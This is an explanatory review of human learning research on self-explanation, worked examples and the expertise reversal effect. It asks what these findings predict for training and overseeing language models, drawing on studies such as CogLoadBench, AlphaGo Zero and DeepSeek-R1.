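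Greater attention or effort doesn't explain these results well, because people who were simply trying harder should have learned the colours better too, and those who explained learned them worse. Another explanation is that a prompt draws attention to whatever it mentions, at the expense of everything else. This might account for Berthold's results, since that prompt was about concepts. It doesn't fit the vehicle results well, because that prompt asked about one particular vehicle and, if anything, should have directed people to its peculiarities. The evidence that explaining pulls people towards broad patterns is fairly strong, at least for adults learning made-up categories. In the charity study, though, the difference between the effect of explaining on exceptions and its effect on people who fitted the patterns was only borderline (p = 0.054). Williams and colleagues suspect that participants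 who met an exception to the age pattern switched to the personality pattern instead of giving up on patterns, and so made extra mistakes about ordinary cases too.

Williams and Lombrozo (2013) found that explaining leads learners to use what they already know when they judge how far a pattern extends. Whether this helps or hurts presumably depends on whether their prior beliefs are sound.

A pull towards broad rules is useful when the rules have no exceptions. Spreading out a row of tokens never changes how many there are, and the two sides of an equation are always equal. A child who generalizes from a few such cases will be right, which may be part of why explaining has worked well in mathematics and science lessons. Williams and colleagues' account would also explain why prompts add little after a good lesson, since the lesson has already made the pattern plain.

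Even an imperfect rule can help with new cases. People in the vehicle experiment could do well by memorizing ten colours, and they were never tested on an eleventh vehicle in a new colour. On that vehicle, someone who knew the climate rule would have been right about eight times in ten, if exceptions stayed equally common, while someone who knew only the colours would have had to guess. The people who did worst on the experiment's main measure might well have done best on new vehicles.

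Exceptions can also lead to a better rule, as when an anomaly prompts scientists to replace a theory. The boy who corrected his idea of how blood circulates could find a better account because a second loop through the heart explained the new fact. No better rule was available for the vehicles, because the researchers had chosen the exceptions at random.

If two vehicles break the climate rule, a learner can't tell from the labels alone whether the rule has exceptions or somebody mislabelled the vehicles. People who explain will tend to keep the rule in either case. That is a mistake if the exceptions are real, but it is the right response if the labels are wrong, as some are when developers train a model on a weaker supervisor's judgments.

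## Apprentices who outgrew worked examples

In 1985 John Sweller and Graham Cooper compared two ways of learning to solve problems. Some students only practised, while others studied worked examples paired with similar practice problems. The second group learned more. This went against a common view in mathematics teaching, that students learn to solve problems by solving a lot of them. *Encountering the expertise reversal effect with a computer-based environment* (Reisslein, Atkinson and colleagues, 2006) reports that many later studies by Sweller's group support such pairs. It also cites a 1993 study by Trafton and Reiser in which the pairs worked better than examples alone, so some practice seems necessary.

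Psychologists call the advantage of studying solutions the worked-example effect. Sweller attributes it to the search that a beginner without a method must do to find one. She has to keep the goal, her current position and several possible moves in mind at once, which can fill her working memory. She may reach the answer without noticing the general method that got her there. A worked example removes the search, so she can think about why each step follows.

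Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance*, screened 8,033 abstracts and kept 43 articles reporting 55 studies. On average, worked examples raised mathematics scores by g = 0.48. They helped both students first learning a skill and students practising one.

The same meta-analysis found that worked examples helped less when they came with prompts to self-explain. Learning & the Brain, a site for teachers, reports the researchers' guess that students' explanations were often poor. By contrast, Clearing House Unterricht lists an advantage of 0.36 for prompted students who studied worked examples in the meta-analysis of 69 comparisons. That figure comes from experiments that compared prompted learners with unprompted ones. Barbieri's team instead compared studies that used prompts with studies that didn't, and those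 studies may also have differed in topic, age group or the quality of the examples. Prompts could therefore help a little in a given lesson even though the studies that used them had smaller effects. Neither result suggests that a prompt adds much to a good worked example.

Correct examples alone also worked better than incorrect examples or a mixture of the two. But Siegler found that children learning about the equals sign learned more from explaining both right and wrong answers than from explaining only right ones. He compared randomly assigned groups directly, so his result is better evidence for that topic, where most children make the same few mistakes. An incorrect example is probably less useful to a student who would never have made the error.

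### From worked examples to problems

In *When problem solving is superior to studying worked examples*, Kalyuga, Chandler and colleagues (2001) studied apprentices in mechanical trades over a long period of training. According to Reisslein and colleagues, the apprentices were learning about relay circuits and how to program them. A relay is a switch that an electric current opens or closes. A circuit of relays can enforce a rule, such as letting a motor run only if someone has pressed the start button and the safety guard is shut. A worked example might start with such a rule and show, step by step, how to build a program that enforces it.

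The apprentices knew little about the subject when they began. Some studied a series of worked examples and others solved problems, and then both groups took tests. Kalyuga and colleagues report that at this stage the apprentices who had studied worked examples scored higher and rated their mental load as lower.

As training went on, the advantage disappeared and then reversed. The examples became redundant because they told the apprentices what they already knew, and "problem solving proved superior". Kalyuga and colleagues link the reversal to how much a learner knows about the subject. A fixed number of lessons would therefore be a poor guide to when a particular apprentice should stop studying examples.

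The long training period makes this study more convincing than a single comparison between strong and weak students. Strong students may do better without help because of their greater general ability, but here the pattern changed as the same apprentices learned more. Other changes over time could also explain it, such as apprentices getting bored after reading so many solutions.

*The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* (2012) describes an experiment that avoids both problems. The researchers gave 93 students an introduction to statistical data analysis. To create "experts", they gave a randomly chosen half a version with extra examples and illustrations that made it easier to understand. All the students then used a computer program on the subject, either with explanations or without them. The reversal appeared on the transfer test but not on the memory test.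 Because the experts were chosen at random, they weren't already more able or motivated than the others. They had only read a better introduction, so it may not take much knowledge for explanations to stop helping.

Reisslein and colleagues found that the best order for worked examples and practice problems depended on students' prior knowledge. They taught 185 engineering students to calculate the resistance of electrical circuits. Some students studied each worked example before trying a similar problem, and others tried the problem first. Students who had scored low on a pretest learned most when the example came first, and those who had scored high learned most when the problem came first. Averaged over all students, the order made no difference.

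### The reversal across 60 studies

In 2025 Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod published a meta-analysis of expertise reversal that covers 60 studies, 176 effect sizes and almost 6,000 participants. Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* summarizes the results. Learners with little prior knowledge did better with a lot of support than with a little (d = 0.505), while learners with more prior knowledge did worse (d = −0.428).

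The harm to knowledgeable learners is nearly as large as the benefit to beginners. That harm is larger than one might expect if advanced students just skimmed the help they don't need and lost a little time.

The reversal was stronger in older students and strongest in higher education, although there were few studies of primary schools. It was weaker in languages and the humanities. Perhaps solutions in those subjects less often follow fixed steps that a student can master and then find redundant, but this is a guess. As with any meta-analysis, the averages will be too high if researchers who found no reversal tended not to publish.

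These averages don't show how much a student must know before support starts to do harm. Learning & the Brain points out that prior knowledge and support are both matters of degree, with no exact line between low and high. A student who counts as advanced in one study might be a beginner in another. Teachers can use the finding to decide which of two classes needs more structure, but not how much either class needs.

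### Explaining also takes prior knowledge

The studies described so far varied how much help students received. Leppink, Broers and colleagues (2011), in *Self-explanation in the domain of statistics*, also tested whether students need some knowledge before explaining helps them. They recruited 130 first-year psychology and health sciences students who had taken no university statistics course, and 105 completed the experiment. The researchers used a questionnaire on statistical reasoning to divide the students into a lower and a higher half, then randomly assigned the students in each half to one of four ways of studying.

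The topic was the sampling distribution, which describes how a statistic such as an average varies from one sample to another. Everyone read the same four-page text and studied for an hour in total. One group reread the key passage until time ran out. A second group answered nine questions about it, such as what the "expected value" of a statistic means. A third group answered the questions and then combined their answers into arguments for or against three statements. A fourth group read arguments the researchers had written.

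One false statement was that a random sample from a population with an average of 10 also has an average of 10. The averages of all possible samples of that size would average 10, but any one sample's average might be 9.6 or 10.3. To explain this, a student has to connect three ideas from the text. Students in the third group had to make the connections themselves, while the fourth group could read them.

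| How students spent the hour | Understanding, less prior knowledge | Understanding, more prior knowledge | Mental load, less prior knowledge | Mental load, more prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rereading | 4.83 | 5.42 | 4.83 | 5.25 |
| Answering questions | 5.14 | 5.00 | 5.64 | 5.23 |
| Answering questions and writing arguments | 4.64 | 6.79 | 6.21 | 5.93 |
| Reading worked-out arguments | 6.00 | 5.85 | 5.92 | 6.62 |

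The understanding scores are averages out of 10 on a multiple-choice test, and students rated their mental load while studying on a scale of 1 to 9. Students who knew less did best when they read somebody else's arguments and worst when they had to write their own (d = 0.96). Students who knew more did best when they wrote arguments. Everyone had an hour, so extra study time can't explain the difference, though it might in many earlier experiments on self-explanation.

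The evidence is stronger for the students who knew less. Among those who knew more, writing arguments beat reading them by about half a standard deviation, but that comparison included only 27 students, so the gap could be due to chance. The study does show that the best method depended on what students already knew, at least for understanding. On a second test, which asked for definitions and other separate facts, the students who knew more scored higher whichever method they used.

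Leppink and colleagues think the students who knew less didn't have enough knowledge to base an argument on. A student who misunderstands "expected value" and builds an argument on it practises that mistake. Wrong explanations did no visible harm in the studies by Chi and colleagues, but in those studies the next sentence of the text could correct them. In an argument that links three ideas, an early mistake can affect more of the reasoning.

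In a randomized experiment on basic chemistry problems, Ionas, Cernusca and Collier (2012, *Prior Knowledge Influence on Self-Explanation Effectiveness When Solving Problems*) also found that prior knowledge affected how much self-explanation helped students. Students benefit more on average from producing an explanation than from receiving one, but Leppink's results suggest that this average includes some who should write their own and others who should first read a good one.

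### Why help can become a hindrance

Expertise reversal has at least four possible causes. The usual explanation is redundancy. As Likourezos and Kalyuga explain it, experienced learners can rely on solutions they already know, so reading a worked example gives them unnecessary work. Someone who knows how to multiply 17 by 24 by splitting the 24 gains nothing from the four steps, but still has to read them and check them for anything new.

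A worked example can harm a skilled learner because it is redundant or because its method conflicts with the learner's own, such as computing 17 × 24 as 17 × 25 − 17. These are separate causes, although both take up working memory. Conflict should do harm mainly when the two methods differ, but redundancy should do harm even when they are the same.

The third possibility is lost motivation. Learning & the Brain describes a theory that people are more motivated when they feel competent, connected to others and free to make their own choices. Help can make a beginner feel competent, but a more advanced student may feel held back by it and stop trying.

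Solving a problem also gives a student practice in remembering. Corral and colleagues (2023) point out that a student who tries a problem can recall and apply the method, whereas a worked example already contains both the method and its application. Many experiments show that recalling something strengthens memory of it. A beginner has no method to recall yet, so this practice would become useful only later. On this account, worked examples don't harm advanced students except by taking up time they could have used better.

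The evidence only partly separates these causes. In the apprentice study, beginners who studied examples reported less mental load than beginners who solved problems. This supports the idea that examples save working memory early on, but doesn't show that they waste it later.

Leppink's ratings give less support to the working-memory account. Students who read worked-out arguments reported the highest load on average, and the study method's effect on load didn't differ reliably between students who knew less and those who knew more. Leppink and colleagues suggest that the effort was useful for students who knew less and wasted for those who knew more. That may be true, but students gave only one rating for all their mental effort, which can't distinguish useful effort from wasted effort. If a high rating can count as good in one group and bad in the other, the ratings barely test the theory.

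The experiment that used random assignment to make some students more expert is better evidence for redundancy. Those students had only read a slightly clearer introduction, so they had little reason to resent help and little time to develop their own methods. Lost motivation and conflicting methods are therefore unlikely to explain the result, although it comes from a single experiment with 93 students.

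Redundancy doesn't explain the circuit study as well. Students saw the same number of worked examples and solved the same number of problems in either order. If reading unnecessary solutions were the only harm, advanced students should have done about equally well both ways, but they did better when they tried the problem first. This fits the idea that recalling a method is useful, because students who start with the problem have to remember what to do instead of copying the steps of a solution they have just read. The study can't rule out that trying first was also more motivating.

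Of the possible causes, conflict between methods has the least direct support. Researchers could test it by teaching people one method and then giving them worked examples that use either that method or a different one, but none of the experiments described here made that comparison. Most likely several causes contribute, and their importance varies with the material.

### Removing the steps one at a time

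If beginners need worked examples and advanced students need problems, a teacher has to move students from one to the other. One way is fading, in which the teacher removes steps from the examples as the student's skill grows. In backward fading, the teacher removes the last step first.

Reisslein and colleagues used problems about household circuits. In one, an aquarium pump with a resistance of 20 ohms and a light with a resistance of 40 ohms are wired in parallel to a 5-volt battery, and the student has to find the total resistance. The solution has three steps:

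1. Divide the voltage by each resistance to get the two currents: 5 / 20 = 0.25 amps and 5 / 40 = 0.125 amps.
2. Add them to get the total current: 0.375 amps.
3. Divide the voltage by the total current: 5 / 0.375 ≈ 13.3 ohms.

In the first example of this type, the student reads all three steps. The second example has different numbers and stops after step 2, so the student has to do the final division. The third shows only step 1, and the fourth shows no steps. The computer gives the correct answer after each attempt. Students therefore practise the end of a solution before they have to produce a whole one.

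Earlier studies of probability problems had suggested that backward fading helps. Reisslein and colleagues expected it to work better than ordinary pairs of examples and problems, but it did no better among their 185 students. One reason may be that the steps disappeared at the same rate for everyone. Students who already knew the material still had to read a full example, while struggling students lost each step whether or not they had understood it.

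In *Does learning from worked-out examples improve tutored problem solving?*, Renkl, Schwonke and colleagues tested fading in a computer program that teaches geometry. The program already gave hints and feedback, so students in the comparison groups had plenty of help. Students in every group had to give a reason for each step. Some later trials included adaptive fading, in which the program removed steps according to how well each student was solving and explaining them.

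| Trial | Students | Result for students who had faded examples |
|---|---|---|
| German laboratory, March 2006 | 50 | Similar scores in less time |
| German laboratory, April 2006 | 30 | Better understanding of concepts, in less time |
| US laboratory, autumn 2006 | 45 | No difference in scores or time |
| US classrooms, early 2007 | 51 | Adaptive fading beat problem solving on a delayed test (d = 0.96) |
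| German laboratory, March 2007 | 57 | Adaptive fading beat the other two groups combined on transfer, immediately and after a delay |
| US laboratory, April 2007 | 62 | No difference |

The results are mixed, but adaptive fading looks more promising than a fixed schedule. The largest effect comes from a comparison of only 22 students and is also the least certain, with a plausible range of about 0.1 to 1.8. The German trial in March 2007 is more persuasive because the advantage appeared on both tests, though it was modest, accounting for 8 or 9 per cent of the variation in scores. But its main comparison combined fixed fading with problem solving, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from adapting to each student.

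Adaptive fading depends on knowing what the student can already do. The geometry program could estimate this because it had the correct answer to every step and could also check the student's reasons. A teacher who couldn't check the student's steps wouldn't know which steps to remove from the worked examples.

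## What these studies predict, and whether their causes exist in a model

If models and their overseers learn roughly as students do, the human experiments support five predictions about how to train and check AI systems. Any of them could be false, so the table pairs each with a result that would refute it.

| Prediction | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Learners gain more from explanations they produce than from supplied ones, most clearly on transfer | Equally accurate supplied explanations lead to the same or better scores on unfamiliar problems |
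| Explaining an answer known to be right teaches more than explaining one's own unchecked answer | Both teach equally well, on problems the learner often gets wrong |
| Help that raises a weak learner's results lowers a strong one's, so help should shrink as skill grows | The same help, on the same problems, benefits weak and strong learners about equally |
| Explaining wrong or irregular material leads to confident error | Learners who explain such material make no more errors, and are no surer of them, than learners who only study it |
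| Overseers judge better when they must explain an answer before accepting it | Given equal time, overseers who explain are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones |

In the meta-analysis of 69 comparisons, students who produced explanations outscored students who received them by about a third of a standard deviation. There is weaker evidence for the claim that explaining helps most with transfer, meaning problems that go beyond the material studied, which the psychologist Tania Lombrozo (2024) makes in *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds*. Clearing House Unterricht lists nearly the same average effects for tests of transfer (0.53) and recall (0.50). Most of those studies also compared explaining with no explanation, so they can't show whether students given an explanation would have done just as well on transfer.

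Siegler's five-year-olds learned more from explaining an adult's correct answer than from explaining their own reasoning. Lombrozo gives an example that suggests how explaining can help even a learner who starts without a reason. A child looks inside her shoe before putting it on because she has seen her parents do it. Asked why, she says she is checking for spiders. This is false as a self-report, since she was only copying, but if her parents do check for spiders, she has worked out something true about shoes. Her guess was likely to be right because the habit was sensible. If she had been explaining a pointless habit of her own, she could have invented an equally plausible reason and learned something false.

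Expertise reversal is supported by a large body of research, but individual studies don't always show a full reversal. Kalyuga reports that when the apprentices who learned about relay circuits wrote programs, worked examples began 0.90 standard deviations ahead of problem solving and were still 0.23 ahead after training. In a second experiment, on writing equations for the circuits, problem solving went from 0.26 ahead to 0.75 ahead. The advantage shifted toward problem solving in both experiments, as predicted, but it didn't reverse in either. It did reverse in a third experiment, where 17 trainees at first learned more from worked examples than from designing circuits on screen (0.69) and later learned less (−0.33).

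Whether help benefits a learner also depends on how difficult the material is. Kalyuga describes a chemistry lesson in which pictures, such as a burner to represent temperature, helped weaker pupils and hindered stronger ones when the lesson dealt with two properties of a gas at a time. When it dealt with three, the pictures helped both groups. *The Effects of Question Prompts and Worked Examples* also mentions a study of mathematical argument in which worked examples were especially useful to students who already knew more. Even a strong learner is a beginner when the material is hard enough, so demonstrations might help a model with problems it can't solve even if they hinder it on problems it can.

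The prediction about irregular material comes mainly from the vehicle and charity experiments, where people who explained made more errors when a pattern had exceptions. The prediction about confidence has less evidence, though Kuhn and Katz's students defended causal claims by describing mechanisms and ignored the data. The danger seems to arise when learners take the material to be true. *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (2025) combines 42 papers on examples that contain mistakes. In this meta-analysis, learners gained more when they explained the errors or read explanations of them than when they did neither.

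The distribution of errors probably matters too. Suppose a person labels 1,000 training examples and gets 100 wrong. If the mistakes are random, a model that learns a broad rule may not reproduce them, and may become more accurate than its labels. But if all 100 come from one misunderstanding, such as forgetting to carry in multiplication, they follow a rule that the model can learn. The prediction is therefore most plausible for systematic mistakes and for genuine exceptions.

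People tend to overestimate how well they understand zippers and microwaves until they try to explain how one works, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. An overseer who has to explain a model's answer may likewise discover that she doesn't follow it. But that isn't the same as finding an error, and someone who sets out to explain why an answer is right may think of a reason even if it is wrong. It may help to criticize the explanation afterwards as if somebody else had written it. Lombrozo describes an experiment in which people judged arguments without knowing that some were their own from earlier, and they correctly rejected their own invalid arguments about two-thirds of the time.

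### Working memory and awkward prompts

The prediction about overseers concerns people, so it doesn't require a model to learn as a person does. The other four predictions do require this, at least when the learner is a model.

The usual explanation for expertise reversal is that working memory holds very little. *United Minds or Isolated Agents?* (2025) treats a model's limited capacity to attend to text as the counterpart of working memory and applies the same theory of overload to both. *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models* (2025) draws a similar analogy but acknowledges critics who warn against directly equating human and machine cognition.

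In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) introduce CogLoadBench, a set of tests that present the same problem in easier and harder ways. They gave it to five fairly small open models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect. In one mathematics problem, Julia owns 276 tarts, hands out 4 sets of 11, gets back 19 and loses 10, and the model has to work out how many she has. The prompt also contains other problems, which the model should ignore. In the hardest version of the shuffling test, statements about Julia's tarts are mixed with statements from the other problems. Labels still show which problem each statement belongs to and its place in the sequence, so the model has all the information it needs.

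| Change to the prompt | Mathematics | Chains of facts | Analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements shuffled within each problem | 89.5% → 76.3% | 97.9% → 95.4% | 49.7% → 29.0% |
| Statements shuffled across problems | 89.5% → 55.1% | 97.9% → 83.7% | 49.7% → 18.5% |
| One part left for the model to infer | 88.9% → 81.0% | 91.3% → 54.4% | 48.6% → 37.3% |
| Fifty problems in the prompt instead of one | 89.3% → 75.3% | 93.3% → 78.6% | Not tested |
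| Three words to remember | 88.3% → 88.5% | 97.2% → 95.9% | 45.0% → 38.5% |

Larger models have similar trouble. When Gupta and colleagues added irrelevant passages to questions about legal contracts, the average score of four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, fell by 26.9 points out of 100.

These results show that models are sensitive to presentation while answering. Gupta and colleagues didn't train the models on the easier or harder versions and test them afterwards, so the results don't show that working memory limits how models learn. In an expertise-reversal experiment, students study with or without help and then take a test without it, whereas in CogLoadBench the awkward presentation is part of the test. A student would probably also do badly on an exam with shuffled sentences, but her score wouldn't show what she could learn from a worked example.

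It isn't clear that the models ran short of anything like working memory, either. The task of remembering three words left average accuracy in mathematics almost unchanged, because a gain of 14.5 points by one model, Llama3.1-8B, offset losses of 1 to 6 points by the other four. In any case, the task is a poor imitation of the human one, because a model doesn't have to hold the words in mind as a person does. They are still in the prompt, so it can attend to them again.

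Gupta and colleagues also trained a small classifier to detect harder presentations from a model's internal activity. If all five kinds of difficulty drew on one limited resource, a classifier trained on four of them should recognize the fifth. It recognized extra problems very well and shuffled statements moderately well, but was close to chance on the other three. This is some evidence against a single limited resource, though different measurements might have revealed one. Gupta and colleagues don't assume that people and models share a mechanism, and they leave a matched experiment on people to future work.

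### What a redundant step does in training

Training a model to imitate a step changes it very little if it already assigns that step a high probability, whereas a student has to use attention to read even a step they expect. This difference matters for expertise reversal. For each token in a demonstration, the basic correction to that token's score is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gave it. The correction is therefore 98 times as large for a token given a probability of 0.02 as for one given 0.99.

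A demonstration that uses a conflicting method has a much larger effect. If the model would have solved 17 × 24 as 17 × 25 − 17, a demonstration that splits the 24 into 20 and 4 pushes it away from a method that worked. Of the possible causes of expertise reversal, conflict had the least direct support in students, but it may be the most likely in models. Training on text unlike the model's own output may also do harm, regardless of the model's skill, and the two causes will be hard to separate.

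People benefit from recalling a method, and something similar plausibly happens in reinforcement learning, where the model has to produce the steps itself. Lost motivation has no obvious counterpart in either kind of training.

### Learning without new information

It is puzzling that people learn by explaining, since they receive no new information. Lombrozo calls this kind of learning "learning by thinking" and argues that both people and machines do it. She opens with an example from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. When asked whether 420 is 60 per cent of 700, GPT-4 answered no, calculated that 0.60 × 700 = 420, and then corrected itself.

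Lombrozo's answer to the puzzle is that a mind can contain information in a form it can't yet use. For example, rewriting MDCXLVIII as 1648 adds no information, but makes it much easier to see that the number is even. Explaining, comparing and reasoning rewrite knowledge in this way. For language models, she cites research that attributes part of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning to how facts are distributed in the training data. A model may have learned from one text how A relates to B, and from another how B relates to C, without seeing A and C together. Writing down the step through B lets it combine two fairly reliable inferences instead of making one unreliable guess.

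That research mostly concerns how a model reaches an answer. Lombrozo also describes a training experiment in which AI agents learned tasks involving cause and effect or relationships between objects. Agents that had to predict an explanation along with each solution did better than agents that received the explanation as input. They also relied less on features that were easy to notice but misleading. This resembles the advantage students get from producing explanations, although the agents learned to reproduce explanations supplied with the tasks rather than construct their own.

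Lombrozo doesn't claim that the mechanisms are the same in people and machines. She expects the two to diverge as machines overcome human limits on memory and processing, or when machines work in narrow domains where they can predict what they will need to know. For example, a system with very reliable memory can look up an answer that one with less reliable memory has to work out again. If she is right, the human findings will become a poorer guide as models improve. Reasoning at length can also make a model perform worse, and a preprint by Lombrozo and others, mentioned on the podcast Many Minds, covers cases where it does.

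Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that calling the text a model writes before its answer "thinking" misleads users and researchers, because it implies that the steps resemble a person's and show how the model works. Their argument is a good reason not to trust a chain of thought as a self-report. It weakens the predictions less, because these concern how well a learner performs after training. Training on explanations could improve a model's performance even if writing them was nothing like human thought.

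### Slightly advanced students and teachers who know the answer

Even if a cause carries over to models, the human studies cover only a small part of the relevant range of skill. Their "experts" were mostly students somewhat ahead of their peers. In the statistics experiment, reading a clearer introduction was enough to count as one. Kalyuga and colleagues chose narrow classes of tasks so that trainees could improve noticeably within several weeks, whereas Kalyuga notes that high-level professional expertise takes years.

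A pattern found between beginners and slightly advanced students may not hold at higher levels of skill. *Educational Implications of Expertise Reversal Effects in Learning and Performance* (2012) mentions studies in which less experienced medical students sometimes recalled specific cases better than seasoned practitioners. Even among people, then, more experience doesn't improve every kind of performance.

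A larger difference is that somebody knew the right answer in the teaching experiments. The adult in Siegler's experiment knew how many tokens were in each row, and the geometry program could check every step before selecting which ones to remove. Researchers also needed the answers to mark the tests and identify the more advanced students. None of these experiments involved a student who had surpassed the teacher. No classroom study has tested whether the trend extends that far, which would make a weaker teacher's help useless or harmful to a stronger model.

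AI training with a verifier is fairly similar to the human experiments, because the verifier can check whether an answer is right even if no person could have found it. Without a verifier, an overseer may have to judge an explanation when no one knows the right answer.

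## AlphaGo Zero and DeepSeek-R1-Zero: learning without human examples

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. Its developers had first trained it to predict the moves of human experts and then improved it with reinforcement learning. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a successor that started from random moves and learned without any human games.

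AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself. Its neural network gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win. Before choosing a move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, spending more of them on moves that turn out well. Suppose that early in a game the network gives a move a probability of 10 per cent, but 1,000 of the 1,600 simulations try it. Training then pushes the network's probability for that move towards 1,000/1,600, or about 63 per cent. When the game ends, training also pushes the network's estimate of the winner towards the actual result. Leaving out a small technical term, training reduces

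loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

where z is the result (1 for a win and −1 for a loss), v is the network's estimate of it, and p and π are the probabilities that the network and the search give to each move.

For comparison, the researchers trained a second network of the same design to copy the moves in amateur players' games. They used nearly the same formula, but set π to 1 for the move the human had played and 0 for every other move, whereas the first network's π came from its own search.

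### Worse at predicting people, better at Go

The human-trained network was better at predicting professionals' moves: its first choice matched the professional's in 54.3 per cent of positions, against 49.0 per cent for the self-play network after three days of training. But when both networks played Go, the human-trained one was stronger only at first, and the self-play network was beating it within 24 hours of training. After 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol.

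A network can predict professionals' moves less accurately and still play better, because professionals make mistakes. When a professional chose a weak move, a network that prefers a stronger one is marked wrong. Many positions also offer several moves of about equal value, and a network that has only played itself was not trained to pick the one professionals favour. After 47 hours, AlphaGo Zero's favourite corner sequence was one that professionals also play, but it later came to prefer a variation that was new to Go. It learned ladders, which are long capturing sequences that people learn as beginners, late in its training.

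A larger version that trained for 40 days played better, yet it agreed with professionals slightly more often, in 51.3 per cent of positions. The self-play network was also better at predicting which professional would win. Its average error was 0.177, compared with 0.207 for the human-trained network, on a scale where calling every game even would score 0.25. (These figures are from the paper's results table, which contradicts its main text on which network predicted better.) This comparison is less fair, because the researchers gave winner prediction only a hundredth of its usual weight when they trained the human-trained network.

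### Reinforcement learning without worked solutions

This method suits Go because the rules settle who has won. Mathematics problems with a numerical answer are similarly easy to check, and in 2025 DeepSeek used them, along with coding, science and logic problems, to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Developers usually have a model imitate worked solutions before they start reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the team skipped this step because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model tried.

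DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model trained only to predict text. It made 16 attempts at each question and was rewarded for correct answers and for marking its reasoning as separate from its answer. The content of the reasoning did not affect the reward. During training, its success rate on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common of several answers raised the rate to 86.7 per cent, well above the average human competitor's score.

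The model's answers also grew longer, and it more often checked its work or tried another approach. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, solutions written by people often leave out these steps, so a model that imitates those solutions doesn't practise the steps.

AlphaGo Zero and R1-Zero provide little evidence about self-explanation. AlphaGo Zero never had to explain its moves. R1-Zero wrote out its reasoning to find an answer rather than to make sense of one it had been given, and DeepSeek didn't compare it with a model that learned the same material without explaining. Both systems learned from outcomes, so they are evidence about whether a learner can progress beyond human examples.

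### Why DeepSeek put demonstrations back

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, R1, which began by imitating a few thousand demonstrations. According to the paper, DeepSeek did this mainly to make a better product.

R1-Zero generated the solutions for these demonstrations, and the researchers kept those that were readable and had correct answers. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. The demonstrations therefore taught R1 a human way of presenting reasoning that R1-Zero had mostly worked out.

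| Test | R1-Zero | Base model after the demonstrations | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9% | 59.0% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 88.1% | 58.0% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0% | 57.5% | 65.9% |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 83.3% |

The 59.0 in the middle column is the score of the original base model after it had imitated the demonstrations and before any reinforcement learning, so the fall from 77.9 doesn't mean that the demonstrations made R1-Zero worse. The base model started at about 16 per cent on AIME, so the demonstrations seem to have helped it a great deal, though less than R1-Zero's long reinforcement learning did. DeepSeek attributes the remaining gap to the small number of demonstrations.

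During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, which made its reasoning more readable but slightly lowered its performance in DeepSeek's tests. That loss may be worthwhile for an overseer, who can't check reasoning she can't read. But DeepSeek warns that R1's first-person style, which came from the company's own choices, may lead users to trust the model more than they should. The rewriting made the reasoning easier to follow, but it didn't make it a more faithful report of how the model reached its answers.

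### Solved examples in the prompt

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that putting a few solved examples in the prompt "consistently degrades" R1's performance, and advises users simply to describe the problem. This looks like expertise reversal, with worked examples hindering a strong reasoner, but the pattern doesn't hold generally for newer models, or even for R1.

*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) found that R1 and another thinking model, QwQ, improved steadily on mathematics as the prompt included more examples with written-out reasoning. Llama 3.3, which isn't a thinking model, got worse. Expertise reversal would predict the opposite, if thinking models are the experts. Both findings about R1 could be true if DeepSeek used fewer examples or examples without the reasoning.

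Examples also helped newer models in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026). The models had to track how fruit names were connected in a hidden network and name the fruit two steps away. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80 per cent accuracy with 32 examples, and Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus also benefited. But the researchers told the models to answer without explaining, so the result may not apply when a model can reason at length. The examples may also have helped mainly by clarifying an unusual task.

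Examples can still do harm in several ways:

- **Length.** In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), more high-quality material in the prompt at first improved accuracy. As the prompt kept growing, accuracy fell below what the model achieved with no examples at all.
- **Distraction.** *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) added irrelevant details to eight logic examples and shuffled their premises, while keeping the reasoning and answers correct. On hard problems, accuracy fell by 9.3 per cent for a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters and by 4.9 per cent for one with 72 billion. Stronger recent models stayed within about 2 per cent of their results with clean examples.
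- **Too little room to reason.** *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that longer examples generally helped base models on a standard mathematics test. On harder problems, examples could restrict how long the models reasoned, so the developers left them out.

The distraction result is the opposite of what we would expect from expertise reversal, since the weaker models were harmed more. The problem with length of reasoning is closer to expertise reversal, because a model that would have reasoned for longer may copy a short example instead. Like CogLoadBench, though, these studies changed only the test prompt, so they don't show what a model would learn from training on the examples.

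### A proof no person could have demonstrated

DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1-Zero's training because it was hard to determine whether they were correct. But a computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics.

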